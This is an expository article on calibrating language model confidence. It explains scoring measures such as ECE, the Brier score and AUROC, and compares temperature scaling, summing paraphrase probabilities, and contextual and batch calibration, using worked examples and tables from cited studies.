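# Calibrating language model answers by changing the prompt or the outputs

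## What it means for a model's confidence to be calibrated

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes an answer by picking one token after another. A confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Confidence is calibrated when, over many answers, it matches the fraction that are correct. For example, about 80% of answers with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

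The formal definition comes from work on image and document classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Perfect calibration then means

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single wrong answer at 0.8 confidence isn't evidence of miscalibration, since one in five such answers should be wrong. Researchers can't check calibration exactly, because confidence varies continuously and a test set is finite, so they group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's accuracy with its confidence.

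A system with a usable confidence score can decline to answer, pass the question to a stronger model, or hand it to a person. For these uses, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, say confidence should have two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of the actual scores. A system can have either property without the other.

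### Where a confidence comes from

The most direct source is the probability of the answer text. For a question $X$ and an answer $Y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, multiply the token probabilities:

$$P_{LM}(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i} P_{LM}(y_i \mid X, y_{<i}).$$

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each at most 1, so long answers tend to score low simply because they have more tokens. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which removes the dependence on length. The model's probability is also spread over the many wordings of one answer ("Washington", "George Washington, the first US president"), which the geometric mean doesn't correct.

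If there is a list of possible answers, a candidate set $\mathcal{I}(X)$, one can divide by the total over the list:

$$P_N(\hat{Y} \mid X) = \frac{P_{LM}(\hat{Y} \mid X)}{\sum_{Y' \in \mathcal{I}(X)} P_{LM}(Y' \mid X)}.$$

The numbers now add up to 1 and look like confidences, but they can still be badly wrong. Asked which process has oxygen and sugar as its products, a model that Jiang and colleagues tested put 1.00 on respiration and 0.00 on photosynthesis, after rounding. The result also depends on the list of answers. If the right answer is missing, the probabilities of the wrong ones still add up to 1.

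In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show the model a question and a proposed answer, usually one the same model has just written, and ask whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". It was poorly calibrated and sat near 50% for typical answers when the prompt had no solved examples, but did much better when examples were included.

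One can also ask the model for a number. Kim and Kang ask the model for its best guess together with a number between 0 and 1 for how likely that guess is to be right. The papers call the reply "verbalized confidence"; a plainer name is "stated confidence". Some prompts use a scale of words instead of numbers, from "very low" to "very high", as does one of the three methods in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026).

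Finally, confidence can be measured by agreement, or self-consistency, which is the share of answers sampled from the same prompt that match. If seven of ten sampled answers are Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 0.7.

Access to the model determines which of these confidence measures are available. The probability of the answer text, its normalized version and P(True) all require token probabilities. A stated number and agreement among samples require only black-box access, which means being able to send text and read the text that comes back. Wang and Zhang point out that many commercial models offer only black-box access.

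An experiment by Kim and Kang makes it hard to believe that these are five measurements of one underlying quantity, "the model's confidence". Using five open models and four question-answering datasets, they fixed each answer and its correctness label, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability. The average score was .149 after a bare question and .732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. The chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one also rose, from .568 to .757. For the stated confidence in the same answers, that chance stayed at .702, so the token probability ranked answers worse than the stated confidence after the bare question and better after the original prompt. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt, and little came from where the answer began.

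Stated confidence, resampling, token probability and P(True) are not safe to use without correction. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tests them on eight models and finds all four methods poorly calibrated for filtering out bad labels.

### Scoring a set of confidences

A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many answers are in each bin, so a large gap between a point and the diagonal may be based on only a few answers.

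Expected calibration error (ECE) takes care of that by weighting. With $n$ answers sorted into $M$ bins, and $n_m$ of them in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{M} n_m \, | a_m - \bar{c}_m |,$$

where $a_m$ is the share of correct answers in bin $m$ and $\bar{c}_m$ the average confidence there. Papers differ in the details. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width; Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each bin and count only the model's top choice; Jiang and colleagues bin every candidate answer, including the ones the model rejected. An ECE of 0.05 in one paper is therefore not quite the same achievement as 0.05 in another.

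The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and a constant 0.5 earns 0.25.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only discrimination. The curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of incorrect answers accepted as the confidence threshold changes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Halving every confidence would not change AUROC, because the ranking would stay the same.

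### Ten answers, six of them correct

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Here are three ways of assigning confidence to those same ten answers.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 on five (four correct), 0.4 on five (two correct) | 0 | 0.20 | about 0.71 |

If a model gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.9 and six are correct, the answers all fall in one bin with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so the ECE is 0.30. Each correct answer adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$, for a total of 3.30 and an average of 0.33. The AUROC is 0.5 because the correct and wrong answers all have the same confidence.

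Moving all ten to 0.6 closes the gap, and ECE drops to zero. The Brier score only falls to 0.24, though, and the ranking is as empty as before. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the general formula for this situation. With accuracy $a$ and a single confidence $q$ on every answer, ECE is $|a - q|$ and the Brier score is

$$a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2 = (q-a)^2 + a(1-a).$$

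The rearrangement on the right explains the table. The term $(q-a)^2$ is the penalty for miscalibration. It is 0.09 when $q$ is 0.9 and zero when $q = a$. The other 0.24 remains unless the model's confidence tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

They do so in the last row. Four of the five answers at 0.8 are correct, as are two of the five at 0.4, so both groups sit on the diagonal and ECE is zero again. The Brier score falls by a further 0.04, which is $0.2^2$, the squared difference between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy of 0.6. The six correct and four incorrect answers form $6 \times 4 = 24$ pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the incorrect answer has the higher confidence in 2. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is $(12 + 5)/24 \approx 0.71$.

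The middle row shows a weakness of ECE. Anyone who knew that this model gets six questions in ten right could write 0.6 next to every answer without reading any of them, and the ECE would be perfect. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for a simulated estimator that knows only the average accuracy. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, which is a score that rewards reporting the true probability of each outcome more than reporting anything else. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. A method that pulls all confidences toward the average accuracy will greatly improve ECE, and only the Brier score or AUROC will show whether anything else improved.

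A model can also rank its answers perfectly but be poorly calibrated. If it assigns 0.99 to the six correct answers and 0.98 to the four wrong ones, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE with ten equal-width bins is about 0.39. This is a much better problem to have than poor ranking, because the scores already separate correct answers from wrong ones and only their scale is off.

ECE can also fall just because a model becomes more accurate. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and improves from six right answers in ten to eight, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.10, though its confidence hasn't changed. Yang and colleagues find this pattern in real comparisons, with a correlation of −0.67 between the accuracy gap and the ECE gap of paired models. When a method changes the answers as well as the confidences, a lower ECE may therefore only reflect higher accuracy.

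### Retraining and rescaling as the yardstick

One of two well-established ways to improve calibration without changing the prompt is to retrain the model. Jiang and colleagues tune it so that the correct answer ranks above the other candidates. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes other training objectives that minimize the squared error between stated confidence and correctness, which amounts to training on the Brier score. Retraining requires the model's weights, and it doesn't eliminate calibration error. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measures confidence by averaging the numbers stated in responses that gave the majority answer. It reports that its method, CalibSFT, cut ECE from 17.62 to 9.67 percentage points on questions resembling the training data and from 30.53 to 18.19 on other questions.

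The other route is to rescale the scores on labelled data, that is, on questions with known answers. The standard tool is temperature scaling. If $z_k$ is the model's score for candidate $k$ (for a language model, the log-probability of that answer), the new confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}.$$

One picks the single number $T$ that gives the correct answers in the labelled set the highest likelihood. A $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution and a $T$ below 1 sharpens it. With $T = 2.5$, for example, two candidates at 0.9 and 0.1 move to about 0.71 and 0.29. The leading candidate stays in the lead, so accuracy cannot change. (The sampling temperature, which controls how random generated text is, applies the same operation to the next token while the model writes. Temperature scaling happens afterwards, to the scores of finished answers.)

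Temperature scaling works well for such a simple method. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) of one image classifier from 16.53% to 1.26%. Kadavath and colleagues tested a model that looked very miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on rewards for the answers people prefer), and found that setting $T = 2.5$ largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

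Fitting $T$ requires labeled examples similar to the questions the model will be used on. When Jiang and colleagues fitted $T$ on one collection of datasets and tested on another, they got 1.35, but 1.13 would have been best. The model became underconfident in places where it had been overconfident. Temperature scaling also needs the scores $z_k$, so Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs*, consider it a poor fit for models that return only text. Some other rescaling methods don't need these scores. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) improves stated confidence and P(True) with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from raw confidence to observed accuracy.

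On a hard multiple-choice test, the model that Jiang and colleagues used started with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.222. Retraining lowered it to 0.144, and temperature scaling then lowered it to 0.075. When applied to the retrained model instead of temperature scaling, rewording the candidate answers lowered the ECE only to 0.122, and adding retrieved text to the question only to 0.130. Accuracy stayed near 43% throughout. The model is old and had three billion parameters, so the exact gaps may not carry over to other models. Still, for anyone with a few hundred labelled questions, rescaling is probably worth trying before more complicated methods.

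### Changing the input, or changing how the outputs are read

Someone who can't retrain the model and has no labels can still change the prompt and process the outputs. They can reword the question, put evidence or solved examples before it, or ask the model for its reasoning or confidence. Once they have the outputs, they can add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer, divide an answer's probability by the total over competing answers, or count how many samples agree.

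The two approaches can overlap, since asking a question in five wordings and counting the agreement does both, but they have different drawbacks. Changing the input can change the answer, and so change accuracy along with calibration. As the ten answers illustrate, ECE may then improve or worsen only because accuracy changed. Reading the same outputs differently leaves the answer unchanged unless the method also selects the answer, as a majority vote does. The drawback there is usually extra computation, since most such methods need more samples or more candidates to score.

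In the literature on prompting, "calibration" can also mean correcting a model's bias toward certain labels. A prompt with a few solved examples can push a model toward, say, "positive" over "negative", whatever the input is. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) estimates this bias from a content-free input such as "N/A" and corrects for it, much as one would zero an instrument. Researchers usually test such a correction by checking whether more answers are right. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, groups the technique with temperature scaling even though it gives the aim as better predictive power. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing computer-system failures, separates its measure of lopsided predictions from probabilistic calibration. This distinction is useful because a classifier can lose its bias toward "positive", gain several points of accuracy, and still assign 0.99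 to answers that are right 80% of the time.

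## Rewording the candidate answers and adding their probabilities

A model spreads its probability over the many wordings of an answer, so a correct answer in an unusual wording gets low confidence. Suppose a multiple-choice test asks for the most populous country in North America and lists the answer as "U.S. of A.". Most of the probability for that answer will go to "USA", "United States" and other common wordings, and very little to the listed one.

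Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem in the title of their paper, *Surface Form Competition* (a surface form is one particular wording of an idea). They report that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" but gave "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

One repair is to cancel out how rare the wording is. Another is to find the other wordings and add their probabilities back.

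### Dividing by the probability without the question

Holtzman and colleagues take the first route. They score an answer $y$ to a question $x$ by how much more likely the question makes it:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P_{LM}(y \mid x)}{P_{LM}(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}.$$

Here $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short piece of text that calls for the same kind of answer without containing the question. In one of their examples, the model has to complete "The bar closed because" with either "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". They compute the probability of each ending after the whole phrase and divide it by the probability of the same ending after "because" alone. A rare wording has a low probability in both cases, so the division largely cancels the effect of its rarity.

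For the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, to 58.0%, from 33.2% when picking the most probable answer. It was best or joint best on 10 of 16 test sets. On ARC Easy, another set of science questions, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many correct answers there are stock phrases, and Holtzman and colleagues suggest that a bias toward likely phrases helps on such questions.

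To check that competition was the cause, they reversed one dataset so that the model scored a single fixed sentence after each option, leaving no other wordings to compete with it. In the bar example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original order, but in the reversed order it was about −12 with either wording. The accuracies are less convincing. If competition had been lowering the accuracy of plain probability, reversing the questions should have raised it, but accuracy rose for four of the eight models, fell for three and stayed the same for one. Some of that may be because the reversed questions sound less natural.

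Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out the most harm this competition can do. If the listed options have a total probability of $m$, the unlisted wordings can have at most $1 - m$. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to other words for a puddle, "puddle" would reach only 0.45. They found that the remainder becomes very small when the prompt lists the options and includes solved examples. With two examples and a model trained to follow instructions, competition could have changed at most 5% of the answers. Dividing each option's probability by its probability without the question generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models they tested.

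The confidence can still be inaccurate when the missing probability is too small to change which answer is chosen. Normalizing 0.55 and 0.35 over the two options gives "whirlpool bath" a confidence of 0.61. Its share would be 0.65 if the missing 0.10 belonged to other words for a bath, and 0.55 if it belonged to other words for a puddle.

Dividing an answer's probability by its probability without the question doesn't help much with this. The result is not a probability and can exceed 1. For example, an answer whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.02 when the question is added gets a score of 20. The scores could be normalized over the listed options, but Holtzman and colleagues and Wiegreffe and colleagues judged the method by accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether the normalized scores would be calibrated.

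### Adding the wordings back

Jiang and colleagues took the second route, alongside their tests of retraining and rescaling. For each candidate answer $Y'$, their method works as follows:

1. Translate the answer into German, keeping the ten best translations, and translate each of those back into English in ten ways.
2. Count how often each of the 100 resulting phrases occurs and keep the five most frequent distinct ones.
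3. Compute the model's probability for each phrase and add them up:

$$P(Y') = \sum_{Q \in \text{para}(Y')} P_{LM}(Q \mid X).$$

4. Normalize the sums over the candidate set.

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.02 and "puddle" has 0.06. Normalizing over the two gives confidences of 0.25 and 0.75. If the paraphrases of "whirlpool bath" add 0.30 and those of "puddle" add 0.02, the sums are 0.32 and 0.08, and the confidences become 0.80 and 0.20. The chosen answer changes from "puddle" to "whirlpool bath", so adding the probabilities of paraphrases can affect accuracy.

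With five wordings of each of four options, the model has to score twenty strings instead of four. The method needs no labelled data, although the translation models are an extra component. (Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, also used back-translation, but on questions and passages, to produce inputs for a separately trained confidence estimator.)

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about Addison, who practised for months before taking a driving test. The options are "excited", "careless" and "devoted", and the correct answer is "devoted". They report a probability of 0.04 for "devoted", but 0.94 for "dedicated", 0.11 for "commitment" and 0.39 for "dedication".

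These four numbers add up to 1.48, so they can't be the raw probabilities of four different answers to one prompt. Such probabilities can total more than 1 only if one answer is the beginning of another, which isn't the case here. Each number may have been normalized separately against the two wrong options, or may come from a prompt in which the new word replaced "devoted". The example still shows that wording matters a great deal, but one shouldn't add its numbers as the method's formula would.

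### What the paraphrases contributed

The main experiments used UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 language model that other researchers had trained on many question-answering datasets. Jiang and colleagues first retrained it with a margin loss. With $s(Y)$ the log-probability of the correct answer and $s(Y')$ that of a wrong candidate, the loss is

$$\sum_{Y' \neq Y} \max(0, \tau + s(Y') - s(Y)),$$

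which penalizes the model whenever a wrong candidate comes within $\tau$ of the correct one. They then applied each of the other methods to the retrained model.

Besides temperature scaling, they tried boosted decision trees, which predict whether an answer is correct from the model's confidence, the spread of probability over the candidates, the lengths of the input and output, and how unlikely the input is under the model. To supply retrieved text, they added the first three sentences of the most relevant Wikipedia article to the question.

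The table gives results for the three-billion-parameter model. The "mixed tests" results are averages over several multiple-choice datasets that were not used for retraining or for fitting the temperature. The "hard test", now known as MMLU, is a collection of questions from many subjects.

| Method | Mixed tests: accuracy | Mixed tests: ECE | Hard test: accuracy | Hard test: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
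| UnifiedQA | 0.769 | 0.095 | 0.437 | 0.222 |
| Retrained with the margin loss | 0.769 | 0.057 | 0.431 | 0.144 |
| Retrained, then temperature scaling | 0.769 | 0.049 | 0.431 | 0.075 |
| Retrained, then decision trees | 0.771 | 0.055 | 0.431 | 0.088 |
| Retrained, then answer paraphrases | 0.767 | 0.051 | 0.429 | 0.122 |
| Retrained, then retrieved text | 0.744 | 0.051 | 0.432 | 0.130 |
| Retrained, then temperature, paraphrases and retrieved text | 0.748 | 0.044 | 0.431 | 0.079 |

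On the mixed tests, paraphrases lowered ECE from 0.057 to 0.051 and accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Adding retrieved text reached the same ECE but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. (The section on adding evidence covers later retrieval work that uses stronger models.) Temperature scaling lowered ECE to 0.049 without reducing accuracy. The tables have no error bars, and a difference of 0.002 between two methods is probably too small to mean anything. The gap is large enough to take seriously on the hard test, where temperature scaling helped about three times as much as paraphrasing.

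The full combination cut ECE on the mixed tests by more than half, from 0.095 to 0.044. Retraining accounted for 0.038 of that 0.051 reduction, and adding temperature scaling alone brought the reduction to 0.046. Adding both paraphrases and retrieved text lowered ECE by only another 0.005, while accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.748. On the hard test, the combination did slightly worse than temperature scaling alone. Most of the improvement on the mixed tests therefore came from retraining and temperature scaling, the two methods that need labelled data.

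The fitted temperature was also too high for the mixed tests, as the previous section described. With the best temperature for those tests, the reliability diagram for the full combination lay almost exactly on the diagonal. Paraphrasing has an advantage here because it has no fitted parameter that could fail to transfer. On the datasets used for fitting, paraphrasing and temperature scaling were also nearly equal, lowering ECE from 0.069 to 0.053 and 0.051 respectively.

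Because Jiang and colleagues bin every candidate, all these values look smaller than they would under the more common definition of ECE. Take four-option questions on which a model always gives its top choice 0.97 and is right 77% of the time. The usual ECE, computed on the chosen answers, is 0.20. The other three options get 0.01 each and are correct about 7.7% of the time, a gap of about 0.067. Averaging over all four candidates gives

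$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.20) + \tfrac{3}{4}(0.067) \approx 0.10,$$

which is half as much. An ECE of 0.05 in the table could therefore correspond to a gap of around 0.10 on the answers a user would actually see.

### When paraphrasing helped and when it didn't

Paraphrasing did not improve calibration on extractive questions, where the answer is a span of words from a passage. ECE was 0.114 before and after, and accuracy fell from 0.401 to 0.393. No other method helped much on these questions. Decision trees did best, with an ECE of 0.103.

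Jiang and colleagues think the null result may be due to the candidates, though they didn't test this. For multiple-choice questions a person wrote the options, but for extractive questions the program keeps the five most probable spans. One of their examples lists both "public official" and "public officials", and both "head of government" and "head of government of a country", so different wordings of the same answer compete as separate candidates. Paraphrasing each span separately doesn't merge these duplicates, and it may even count the same phrase toward two candidates.

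Larger models gained less on the mixed tests. The version with 11 billion parameters already had a low ECE of 0.034 after retraining. Paraphrases raised it to 0.035, and temperature scaling raised it to 0.036. On the hard test, paraphrases lowered ECE from 0.107 to 0.092, compared with 0.098 for temperature scaling.

Results for two smaller models of other designs were in between. For GPT-2 large, with 0.7 billion parameters, paraphrases reduced ECE on the mixed tests from 0.123 to 0.104 but lowered accuracy from 45.0% to 43.6%. Temperature scaling reduced ECE to 0.067. For BART, with 0.4 billion parameters, paraphrases reduced ECE from 0.090 to 0.084, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.064.

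Using more paraphrases improved calibration, but the gains were small beyond ten, and Jiang and colleagues recommend five to ten. Short questions seemed to benefit most. Candidates whose confidence moved at least 20% in the right direction came from questions averaging 187 in length, compared with 320 for candidates whose confidence stayed the same. That comparison leaves out candidates whose confidence moved in the wrong direction, so it doesn't show that paraphrasing is safer on short questions.

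It's also unclear why paraphrasing worked on multiple-choice questions. The prompts listed the options, so other wordings should have taken little probability from them. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that UnifiedQA produces one of the listed options 99.4% of the time on OpenBookQA. The margin loss may have changed this, because it only compares the candidates with each other and does nothing to keep probability on them. We can't tell whether the paraphrases recovered lost probability or just made overconfident numbers less extreme without knowing how much probability lay outside the options after retraining.

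### Adding up meanings in newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2020 or earlier. More recent work still adds up equivalent answers, but it usually skips the translation step and groups answers that the model itself has written.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define the quantity that such methods try to estimate. Let $B(x, z)$ be the meaning of answer $z$ to question $x$, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" have the same value. The probability of meaning $k$ is the sum over every string that expresses it:

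$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z \,:\, B(x,z) = k} P_{LM}(z \mid x).$$

Five back-translations cover a small part of this sum. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) points out that the full sum runs over an infinite set of strings, so nobody can compute it. The usual approximation is to sample answers and count how many have each meaning (see the section on counting agreement).

Nakkiran and colleagues estimated these probabilities for models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models trained further to follow instructions were not reliably well calibrated, and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning first.

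The proposed explanation is based on the training objective. Suppose a base model puts 70% on "Paris"-type answers across questions where it is right only 60% of the time. It could predict text better by lowering the probability of all those strings together, and training tends to find improvements that are easy to learn. This improvement is easy to learn only if the model can estimate which meaning it will express before it starts writing, which it can't do when the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet. Part of this argument is proved and part is conjecture, but the experiments are consistent with it.

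For an instruction-trained model, then, even a perfect sum over wordings may be miscalibrated. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, tested this on three such models with seven or eight billion parameters. They sampled ten answers per question and grouped them with an entailment model, a small classifier that says whether one sentence implies another. Each group $C$ then gets the score

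$$s(C) = \sum_{y \in C} P_{LM}(y \mid x)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and dividing by the total over the groups gives the confidences. A likely answer gains twice here if repeated samples stay in the sum: it turns up more often, and it adds more each time.

At the fixed temperatures that earlier papers used, these confidences were poorly calibrated on two datasets of trivia and search questions, as were confidences from simply counting the answers in each group. Fitting one sampling temperature on labelled examples improved the calibration of both, though changing this temperature can also change the answers. It also improved discrimination. When the spread of probability over the groups was used to detect wrong answers, AUROC for Qwen-2.5-7B on the trivia questions rose from 0.761 to 0.865 with summed probabilities and from 0.766 to 0.853 with counts. Lamb and colleagues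 conclude that the calibration method matters more than the form of the confidence measure, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues' results for much older models.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also adds up the probabilities of sampled answers, but it groups the answers by the distance between numerical representations of their text, so it doesn't need the entailment model. It outputs an entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are across the groups. Low entropy suggests that the model is sure of one meaning, but entropy isn't a probability of being correct.

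*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that takes much less compute and works within a single answer. The method sorts the model's vocabulary into groups of similar tokens in advance. At each step of the answer, it adds up the probabilities of all tokens in the chosen token's group, so that "TV" and "television" count together, along with any token that could begin the rest of the answer. It then multiplies these sums over all steps to get the confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC rose from 0.770 with the plain answer probability to 0.827 on questions people had typed into a search engine, but only from 0.891 to 0.902 on trivia questions.

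This is good evidence that adding up synonyms' probabilities improves discrimination in a fairly recent model, with almost no extra computation. It isn't evidence about calibration, which Cao and colleagues say their method doesn't address. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities and internal token representations, and it can group words that are similar in general but mean different things in a particular sentence.

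Adding up the probabilities of different wordings doesn't help when a question has several correct answers with different meanings. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming an over-the-counter drug for a headache. Acetaminophen and ibuprofen are both right, so a model that knows both will split its probability between them, and grouping answers by meaning will keep them separate. On questions with one correct answer, Llama-3.1-70B had an accuracy of 48.0% and an average confidence, measured by agreement among samples, of 51.3%. On questions with six correct answers, accuracy rose to 61.7% while confidence fell to 35.9%.

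They propose adding up the probabilities of all the sampled answers, regardless of meaning, because unlikely answers contribute little. They report better AUROC on a mixture of questions with one correct answer and questions with several, and little loss on questions with only one. However, the sum no longer measures confidence in a particular answer. A model that puts half its probability on Paris and half on Lyon as the capital of France would get a total near 1.

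## Removing the bias a prompt puts on the answer labels

If a prompt asks for a fixed label, such as "Positive" or "B", each answer has only one wording, so there are no paraphrases to add up. But the label probabilities can still be biased toward certain labels.

Even the order of the solved examples can greatly change accuracy. In *Calibrate Before Use*, a small version of GPT-3 classified film reviews as positive or negative after seeing one example of each. With the same two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative one came first and 51.3% when the positive one came first.

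The paper describes three biases. Majority label bias is a preference for answers that are frequent among the examples in the prompt. On fact questions with four examples, the model repeated an answer from the examples 50.2% of the time, although the correct rate was 24.7%. Recency bias is a preference for answers near the end of the prompt. In one case, most examples were positive but the last was negative, and the model called nearly 90% of reviews negative. Common token bias is a preference for words that are frequent in the training text. On a dataset with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

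The prompt's format also affects accuracy. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) tested 21 models with prompts that differed in field names, label phrases and separators. Even for the largest models, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats and sets of examples reached 35% of the mean. The best format for one model often wasn't among the best for another.

For a given prompt, these biases usually shift all the probabilities in the same direction. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a high probability on most reviews, including negative ones. The probability was still usually higher for positive reviews, so raising the threshold for predicting "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy.

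### Contextual calibration

*Calibrate Before Use* estimates the shift without any labelled data:

1. Keep the instructions and examples, but replace the question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each label.
3. For each real question, divide each label's probability by the one recorded for "N/A".
4. Normalize the results so that they add up to 1.

With $C$ for the instructions and examples, the new probability of label $y$ is

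$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x, C) \,/\, P(y \mid \text{N/A}, C)}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x, C) \,/\, P(y' \mid \text{N/A}, C)}.$$

Suppose the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.7 and "Negative" 0.3 for the input "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 for a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives $0.6/0.7 \approx 0.86$ and $0.4/0.3 \approx 1.33$, which normalize to 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes from positive to negative. With two labels, the method moves the threshold for answering "Positive" from 0.5 to the content-free probability of "Positive", here 0.7.

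Dividing by a label's probability under a content-free prompt resembles Holtzman and colleagues' division by the probability without the question. But the content-free prompt still contains the examples, so the division also corrects for the bias they add. It takes one extra call per prompt, however many questions follow, though the experiments used three and averaged over "N/A", an empty string and a mask marker.

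Removing the label bias raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on news topics from 43.9% to 73.9% when the prompt had no examples. Accuracy had little room to improve where the model already did well. On film reviews with eight examples, it fell from 95.6% to 95.3%.

The choice of content-free input affects the score. On film reviews with one example in the prompt, the smaller GPT-3 scored 66.5% without correction, 69.1% when the input was "the", and 79.4% when it was "the man". Results also still depend on the prompt's format. Voronov and colleagues found that the method had the best average accuracy more often than the two other prediction methods they tested, but one of those was less sensitive to format.

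### When a content-free input misleads

"N/A" can favor one label when the task compares two texts. In one such task, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Batch Calibration* that when both texts were "N/A", and therefore identical, the model leaned toward "entailment", the label for a sentence that does answer the question. Contextual calibration divides by the label probabilities for this "N/A" input, so it corrects for a preference that the match created. On this task, it lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two PaLM 2 models from Google from 81.2% to 56.9%.

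*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own unlabelled texts. It repeats this $M$ times and averages:

$$\bar{P}(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} P(y \mid \text{random text}_j, C).$$

The words are more typical of the task, but the result still depends on the model's output on nonsense text. With 20 random texts, accuracy on the same task was 65.6%, better than with "N/A" but well below the 81.2% it reached without correction.

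### Batch Calibration

Zhou and colleagues avoid artificial inputs and average the model's predictions over $M$ real ones:

$$\hat{P}(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} P(y \mid x_i, C).$$

The method then divides each prediction by this average, as in contextual calibration. It needs no extra model calls, because the model has to process the real inputs anyway. About ten unlabelled inputs were enough for good results, and a running average can update the estimate as more arrive.

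On 13 classification tasks with one example per class, average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.4% for the smaller PaLM 2 model and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger one. Contextual calibration gave 62.4% and 77.8%, so it made the smaller model less accurate. A method that fits a cluster to each label's predictions gave 67.7% and 76.1%, but needed more than 500 unlabelled inputs to become stable.

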